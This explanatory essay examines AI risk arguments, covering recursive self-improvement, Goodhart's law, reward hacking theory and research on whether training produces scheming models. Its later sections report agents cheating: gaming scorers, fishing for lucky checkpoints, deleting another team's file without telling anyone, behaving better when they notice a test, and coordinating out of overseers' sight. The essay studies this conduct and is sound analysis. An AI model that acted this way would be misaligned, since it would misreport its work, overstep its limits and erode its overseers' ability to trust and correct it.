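Going from *I* to 2*I* takes a time of I^(1−r) × (2^(1−r) − 1)/(1 − r), when *r* is not exactly 1. The next doubling starts from 2*I* instead of *I*, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for research to grow about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 10.1 years |
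| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |

(Eth and Davidson time the doublings of software instead of research, so their ratio is 2^(1/r−1). Both ratios fall below 1 when *r* rises above 1.)

When *r* is 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 3.9 years. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall as the software approached the best that the chips could run. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

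Software could still improve quickly if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to recent progress from software and hardware together. The AI would also already be very capable when this progress began.

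### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has grown. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published in the field, and estimated a median *r* of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

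Eth and Davidson raise these figures to a best guess of between 1 and 4. They argue that the estimates cover only training efficiency, and leave out new abilities and improvements that developers add after training. Each of these could plausibly double *r*, but the size of the adjustment is a guess. Without the adjustment, the evidence for a runaway loop is much weaker.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made later estimates for Epoch AI, trust the data less. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they get central estimates above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges extend below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) puts the three central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort, because ideas move between fields. For example, language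 models use a technique inspired by work on image recognition, and a count of language papers would miss that work.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth. They put the yearly growth rates, as natural logarithms, at 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency, and gave computing power about two thirds of the weight. These figures give an *r* of 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. Replacing one reasonable measure of effort with another can therefore move *r* across the threshold.

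#### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect runaway growth have not given nearly enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Chips kept doubling in density about every two years from the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start.

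The example is less damaging than it sounds. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times, while effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. The ratio gives an *r* of about 5. An earlier report by Davidson similarly estimated about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI. If chips could have designed and built their own successors, their numbers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. *r* already accounts for diminishing returns, which stop the loop only if they are steep enough.

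Thorstad argues more convincingly that an AI that is twice as efficient may be only slightly more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in players' ratings. Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by counting a new ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many AIs would. That makes the equation consistent, but it doesn't establish that AIs will keep gaining such abilities. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would be of little use.

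### What the model leaves out

The equation includes only researchers as an input to research. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed in this model.

The *Cobb-Douglas* formula is a common way to include both inputs. It raises each one to a power and multiplies the results. If computing power has two thirds of the weight, research output is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is labour. Eight times as many researchers with the same chips then get only twice as much done. With *K* fixed, Ho and Whitfill have to divide *r* by three, which puts all of their estimates below 1.

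Even that formula may overstate how much AI research can speed itself up, because it assumes labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used company data to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. In their baseline model it does so easily, so AI research could keep accelerating itself. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the newest models, labour could hardly replace computing power at all, which suggests that a shortage of chips would prevent this acceleration. Both estimates rest on limited data.

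Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Learning from small experiments is plausible for improvements that work the same way at every model size, but it helps much less with techniques that work only in the largest models. Nobody knows how many future improvements will be of that kind.

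Better judgement about which experiments to run can speed up research only up to a point. Luuk compares researchers who sometimes pick the best available idea and otherwise pick at random. A researcher who picks the best idea 90% of the time can find good ideas at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10% of the time, however rare good ideas are, because each test takes both equally long. But software tests can be very quick, so this limit would slow AI research less than research in chemistry or medicine.

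The equation also assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead divides research into tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only humans can do. In the extreme case, every task is indispensable. If a tenth of the work then needs people, a company that moves all its staff to that tenth can do research at most ten times as fast. Making AI cheaper wouldn't raise that limit, but training it to do half of the remaining human work would double it.

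Together, these models give good reason to take a runaway loop seriously, but not to be confident that one will happen. Ho and Whitfill think economists have learned most of what they can from existing data. They want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. Such experiments could reveal more about a single number than most experiments on AI risk could.

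### The measurements of 2026

Companies now have several years of data on research with increasingly capable AI. METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewing about 15 employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

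METR used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

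#### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses a small model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to show why a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the causes, Cotra estimates that AI has made software progress two to three times as fast.

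Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then under the Cobb-Douglas formula labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

This reasoning is clear but very sensitive to its assumptions. If computing power has two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, an overall speed-up of two to three times requires labour to speed up by the cube of that, or eight to 27 times. The staff reports are a weak check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Anthropic's earlier self-reported figure of about four times as probably too high.

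Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But doubled progress does not show that *r* is above 1. Even if *r* were 0.8, research would speed up as AI took over more of the work, and would start to slow down only when little was left to take over. To tell whether *r* is above 1, researchers would have to see whether progress kept accelerating after that point without faster growth in computing power.

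#### Work with and without a clear answer

METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's original results, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

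Models' judgement has improved less. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because computers can check the answers.

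In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and asked them to invent a better training technique. Human researchers had recently published one that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch adjusted for Sol's method slowing training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

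Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably been exposed to the human method did better, but still did worse than it.

Epoch's test is consistent with METR's assessment. An AI that writes code and runs experiments well can help Anthropic's researchers a great deal, as long as the researchers choose the ideas and check the results. But the equation dI/dt = I^r describes a company that no longer needs those researchers, and the models in Epoch's test could not have replaced them. The test covered only one invention, and developers have since released stronger models, so Epoch's plan to repeat it is at least as important as the first result.

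### How outsiders checked the AI 2027 model

In April 2025, a non-profit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In a separate forecast, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when companies would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that could do the work of their best programmers faster and more cheaply. Many more people read the story than checked the equations behind the forecast.

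One version of the model extended METR's time horizons. In its simplest form, the horizon doubles at a steady rate. Lifland and Jurkovic also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes *T*, then *n* doublings take:

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large *n* is, this never exceeds 10*T*. So if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months.

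In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique after going through the equations and the code. One objection was that on this curve it hardly matters how good AI is today. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year's work. An AI that starts at 15 minutes needs 13 doublings, which take about 34 months. An AI that starts at one second needs nearly 23, but they take only about 41 months. If every doubling took the same time, the gap would be 44 months instead of seven. The forecast barely changes when its main measurement is wrong by a factor of 900, so it is not really based on that measurement.

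In the model, AI also sped up research along the way. The speed of research, v, followed the formula v = v₀ × (v₁/v₀)^p, where v₀ is the speed now, v₁ is the speed once the superhuman coder arrives, and *p* is the fraction of the way AI has come from now to that point. If v₀ is 1.1 and v₁ is 5, v is about 2.3 at the halfway point. titotal objected that no data supported this curve and that it gave implausible results for past years.

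Lifland acknowledged mistakes and corrected them, but defended an accelerating curve. An AI that can do any task a person can, however long, has an infinite horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point. That is a reasonable argument for *some* acceleration, but not for choosing 10% or for starting the acceleration now.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a new one that put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the speed-up METR has since found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* story. This shows that correcting a model's mistakes need not bring its forecast closer to the truth. It doesn't show that the original equations were right, since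 a forecast can be close for bad reasons.

#### Whether this counts as peer review

Cowen called titotal's critique excellent and took it as more evidence that people who warn about AI should submit their work to journals. But the episode also supports the case for publishing outside journals in one respect, because titotal examined the code and published the results within about three months, and the forecasters replied in public. Many journal referees never run the code, and few readers see their reports.

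But titotal could not make anyone change anything. In the later discussion, a reader who defended journals pointed out that an editor decides before publication whether authors have answered the referees. The *AI 2027* forecasters decided for themselves which of titotal's points to accept, and the reader found some of their answers unsatisfying. Most people who had read the story would never see the critique, and they could easily have assumed from the story's pages of technical appendices that someone had already checked the numbers.

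In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from that summer's models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A journal referee would not have had the internal data needed to reach that judgement.

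However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions, but outsiders can't check its reasoning or repeat its analysis. This partly satisfies critics who want experts to find mistakes, but not those who want an independent editor to insist on corrections or enough published data for anyone to test the result.

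## What happens when a system optimises an imperfect measure

Developers have to train AI on something they can measure. They may want helpful answers, but they train on people's ratings of answers or on tests that a computer can run. Such a stand-in is called a *proxy*. Everyone uses imperfect measures, usually without much harm, so the second link in the chain needs a reason why optimising one hard would make things worse.

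The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart's law* now usually appears in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings. Applicants can no longer learn about a university from its high rejection rate once the university starts aiming for one.

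As a slogan, the law leaves out how much worse things get, and when. A little probability theory helps with both.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose each option has a true value *V* and a proxy score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is the error. *V* and *X* are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone looks at 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest score.

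The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. Scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41 rather than 1, so the winner scores about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6 on average. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3.

So the score exaggerates the winner's value by a factor of two, even though the average error across options is zero. But a true value of 2.3 is still far better than that of a typical option, and it rises with the number of options. With a million of them, the winner's true value would be about 3.4. A less accurate measure only makes the improvement slower. If the errors were three times as large, the best-scoring option out of 1,000 would still have a true value of about 1. This version of Goodhart's law explains why the chosen option is often worse than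 its score suggested, but it gives no reason to expect harder selection to make the result worse.

Optimising an imperfect measure can backfire if its errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose the measure is exactly right for 99% of options and scores the other 1% too high. Suppose also that these errors vary so much in size that the option with the largest error always wins, whatever its true value. The winner is then no better than average whenever at least one option is scored too high.

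| Number of options | True value of the best option | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With ten options, there is a 90% chance that the measure greatly overrates none of them, but with 1,000 options it almost certainly overrates at least one by a large amount. The first row is worrying because the measure with rare huge errors does better on a small test than the one with normal errors. A developer who compared the two on ten options would therefore choose the measure that fails when there are many more options.

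Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They study how the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the value and has a much *heavier tail*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, this average falls back to the average for all options. If the error has a very light tail and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the average rises without limit.

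Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, while the value follows a standard normal distribution. An error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 options, but a value above 10 occurs only about once in 10²³. An option that scores above 10 therefore almost certainly does so mainly because of error.

That paper uses "catastrophic" in a narrow sense. In the worst case the theorem covers, optimising brings no improvement and the result is average. The result can be worse than average only if things that score too highly on the measure also tend to be bad.

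### Objectives that leave something out

This often happens because the designer forgot something or couldn't measure it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. They assume that the person always prefers more of each feature, that resources are limited, and that the robot eventually maximises its objective.

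Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Each goal gets a score, and the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers tell the system to maximise only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement.

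Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the system is maximising only revenue and engagement, so it continues until they are at about 7.1 each and variety and well-being are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

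The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted feature were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something in its objective and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be bad. In the example, variety and well-being can't go below zero, so the damage is limited. If the platform had started with a total of 12, maximising the wrong thing would still have increased the total. Their second theorem gives the condition for unlimited damage, which is roughly that taking any feature to an extreme must reduce well-being through other features by more than it adds. If that holds, and an omitted feature can fall far enough, the person's well-being ends up below any given level.

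The most questionable assumption is that the robot can always gain by giving up what its objective leaves out. As in Thompson's model, even a ruthless system may look after people for as long as it needs their work. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising it can do much better.

#### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

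Skalse and colleagues studied when a proxy is safe no matter how a system optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one way of behaving can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The proxy is *unhackable* if a higher proxy score never means a lower true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, that reward is a hackable proxy for what the owner wants, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If it gets a reward for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth only 1, which is never enough to outweigh a rewarded room.

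But this holds only if the robot makes the same choice about each room every time. If it can choose at random, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time scores 0.5 on average and is worth 1.5, so the less valuable behaviour gets the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives everything the same reward. Average reward depends linearly on how often the system does each thing, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviour. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the system can choose only from a finite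 list of behaviours, however, some useful unhackable pair of rewards always exists.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of behaviours in the wrong order, including a pair that training would never go near. By this standard nearly every exam, sales target and medical test is hackable, and many of them work tolerably well. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built faulty rewards for nine settings. Optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five settings but not in the other four.

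*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition. It starts from a *base policy*, such as the way people normally drive, and requires the proxy to match the true reward reasonably well under that policy. Reward hacking then means that a system trained on the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. This is closer to what people worry about, because it ignores harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward.

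Even a small error in the measure can make an agent fail at its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that has to pass through a useful state on its way to a goal, and a proxy that wrongly gives a small reward for being in that state. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but takes 100 steps each time, an average of 1 per step, while staying in the useful state gives 5 per step. An agent that maximises its average reward stays there and never reaches the goal, even though the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the real one. Similarly, someone who enjoys saving slightly too much could put off spending the money for the rest of their life.

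### What happens in training

These results come from models whose assumptions the researchers chose. To see whether real language models behave similarly, researchers need both the proxy score and the true value, but they normally can't measure the true value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by using an artificial stand-in for the true value. Developers of chatbots often train a *reward model*, a second AI that learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model to score well with a proxy, and then scored the results with the gold model.

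They tracked how far the language model had moved from where it started using *KL divergence*. This takes the answers the trained model gives and averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning rises and falls roughly like this:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α is 2 and β is 1, the gold score peaks at a gain of about 2.7, when *d* is also about 2.7. The gain falls to zero when *d* reaches about 7.4, and beyond that the model is worse than before training. Whatever the constants, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the value of *d* at the peak. Training still appears to be going well by the proxy score.

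Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues noted that their curves look very similar to those from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy examples, which is some evidence that the toy examples capture something real. But the "true" value in their experiments was a score from another AI. People might rate the same outputs differently, and their ratings might fall earlier or later than that score did.

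The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the same formula fitted well. A simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact equation probably matters less than the rise and fall. Some models overdid simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop the decline.

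*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes a gap in the 2022 results. Gao and colleagues varied how many ratings the reward model learned from, but found no clean law for how this changed the curve. A developer therefore can't work out from their formula alone how much a larger set of ratings would help.

#### Why staying close to the original model may not help

During training, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence, hoping the chatbot will keep to outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail completely when rewards have a heavy tail.

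Suppose again that the chance of an answer scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³. An answer that scores above 1,000 then turns up once in a billion. If training makes the chatbot give these answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 15, because such answers score 1,500 on average. Its KL divergence is only about 0.15. If the chatbot instead gives answers that score above a million, it needs to do so only once in 100,000 times to gain the same 15 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed, making 1% of answers score above 1,000 would produce a divergence of about 5,000, so the penalty would easily prevent it.

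Kwa and colleagues then examined two publicly available reward models. The scores mostly looked normal, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text that scored unusually high. If a chatbot used the best of these 1% of the time, it would gain only about 0.03 points, at a divergence of 13. This is reassuring, but they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they tested only one small and one medium-sized model.

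If errors have light tails, the theorem implies that the true value should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and value were not independent, although the theorem assumes they are. They imagine a grader that is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but erratic about middling ones. If its errors are large enough, the highest scores go to middling answers, even though the grader is right on average at every level of quality. In practice, whatever wrongly raises a reward model's score may also make the answer worse, as padding does.

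The best-understood theorem doesn't fully explain the best-known measurement. Researchers can predict that optimising a proxy for long enough may well do harm, but they can't calculate in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm in a new system.

### How often agents cheat

Agents can do more damage than a chatbot that pads its answers, because they run code and change files. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each agent tries every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

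In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This is a small example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the task description included disk space but left out the other team.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each of 20 models the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the rates from the tracker and from Faisal's account of it:

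| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Differences between neighbours in the table may mean little. For Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

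Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a separate, unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, while Gray Swan's rates for the two are identical. In one environment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

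peralice calls these results very tentative, since they came from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, a low rate could mean that a model rarely cheats or that it recognises tests. This matters most for the models at the top of Gray Swan's table, which are the ones people will be most inclined to trust.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. AISI didn't prompt the models to cheat, but The Decoder reports that all of them tried to. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes remarked that an action might be against the rules and then took it. AISI used another AI to find the cheating and treats its figures as minimums because that AI can miss cases.

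### From a lower true score to a catastrophe

Together, the theorems and experiments give this link firmer support than most others in the chain have. Optimising an imperfect measure can destroy value, and capable systems do exploit faults in the measures people give them. The argument for catastrophe depends on this continuing in systems powerful enough to do irreversible damage.

Gray Swan's results are some evidence that cheating fades as systems become more capable, which would count against the link. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though that comparison isn't quite fair because Flash models are Google's cheaper line. An agent that understands people better may also better understand what they meant. These results support the optimists, but newer models may also be better at noticing tests,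 which would weaken the evidence.

A falling rate of cheating doesn't guarantee less harm, however. If agents cheat a fifth as often but do 100 times as many tasks, there will be 20 times as many incidents. AISI also warns, according to The Decoder, that even at a constant rate, more capable models could cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Catching the cheat helped, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Agents that had seen a successful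 cheat were also more likely to cheat on a different problem, at 70% compared with 32%.

These results suggest that agents' errors are not independent. A company that runs 1,000 agents with a 1% cheating rate might expect about ten incidents, but there could be hundreds if other agents see one succeed. Something similar may have happened before the break-in at Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

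Even so, those agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and people stopped them. An imperfect measure leads to catastrophe only if it leaves out something as important as human survival, the system can trade that away, and people keep optimising until it is too late. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can cause such a loss because they assume that it gets whatever its objective calls for and that nobody changes the objective. In the real world, a company usually notices that customers are unhappy and fixes the measure.

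That safeguard works best when things get worse gradually and visibly. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A company would have little time to react to such a collapse, and none if the agent hid it. Whether an agent would hide it depends on what the agent is trying to do. An agent that takes a shortcut it happens to find is much easier to correct than one that cares about the score itself.

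## Which motives training selects

A model can score well in training because its goal is to help its users, because its goal is a high score, or because it has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well in order to be released. Training rewards behaviour, so these motives earn the same reward as long as they lead to the same behaviour. The third link in the chain, that training gives some agents aims nobody intended, therefore depends on which motive training is more likely to produce.

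### Counting the possible motives

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training to gain power later ("scheming"), sets out a version of an argument based on counting the possible motives. A model that scores well because it wants the right thing needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until it has more power. On this argument, the possible models that score well include many more schemers than well-meaning models, so training will probably produce a schemer.

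Carlsmith himself relied on a looser version. He thought that if there are many ways to end up with a schemer, and nobody has a good reason to think training avoids them, people should take the possibility seriously. He put the chance of a schemer at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train models that are capable of scheming.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. Suppose developers train a network on the answers to 500 of 1,024 possible yes-or-no questions. There are 2^524 ways to answer the rest, and nearly all of them get about half of those questions wrong. Someone who counted them would predict that the network would do no better than chance on the rest. In practice, networks often do well on questions they have not seen.

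Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's internal numbers instead of rules. Many different settings can produce the same simple rule, so good rules may be common among the settings even though they are rare among all possible rules. The point is fair, but it implies that the answer depends on what people count. Counting settings also assumes that training is about equally likely to reach any setting that scores well.

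The argument lacks a measure of how likely training is to reach each motive. If 100 motives would all score well, only one of them is intended, and training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of an unintended motive is 99%. With the same 100 motives, if training is 1,000 times as likely to reach the intended one as any particular one of the others, the chance falls to 99 / 1,099, or 9%.

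Belrose and Pope's objection only removes a reason for being confident about the outcome of training; it does not show that training produces good motives. A network can handle new situations capably and still pursue the wrong goal in them, as the agent that collected keys instead of opening chests did.

### From counting to selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a better starting point. It proposes that a motive becomes common in training if it was reasonably likely to begin with and leads to behaviour that training rewards. The post defines a motive as something in a model that favours actions the model expects to lead to a particular result. This definition is meant for predicting behaviour and doesn't require a goal to be stored as a separate object in the network, so it avoids another of Belrose and Pope's complaints about counting arguments.

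The post compares selection to Bayesian updating. Suppose the intended motive starts out ten times as likely as reward-seeking, but flaws in the grading raise the odds of reward-seeking relative to the intended motive by 2% in each round of training. After 200 rounds, those odds have grown by a factor of 1.02^200, or about 52, so reward-seeking is about five times as likely as the intended motive. If both motives scored equally well, the intended motive would stay ten times as likely.

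This gives people something to measure, but a large advantage in one task may not help a motive in other tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find some similar motives about as plausible, and that these carry different risks. So a list of only two motives will probably leave out some important ones.

### When a general habit beats local ones

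*Physics of RL* turns this idea into equations. (RL is reinforcement learning.) It divides a model's attempts at a task into those where it thinks about what the grader wants and those where it doesn't. An *environment* is one kind of training task with its own scoring. In each environment, the model keeps track of three quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the AI reasons about reward
- *s*, its average score when it does
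- *l*, its average score when it relies on habits it learned for that environment

The average score is then:

J = ps + (1 − p)l

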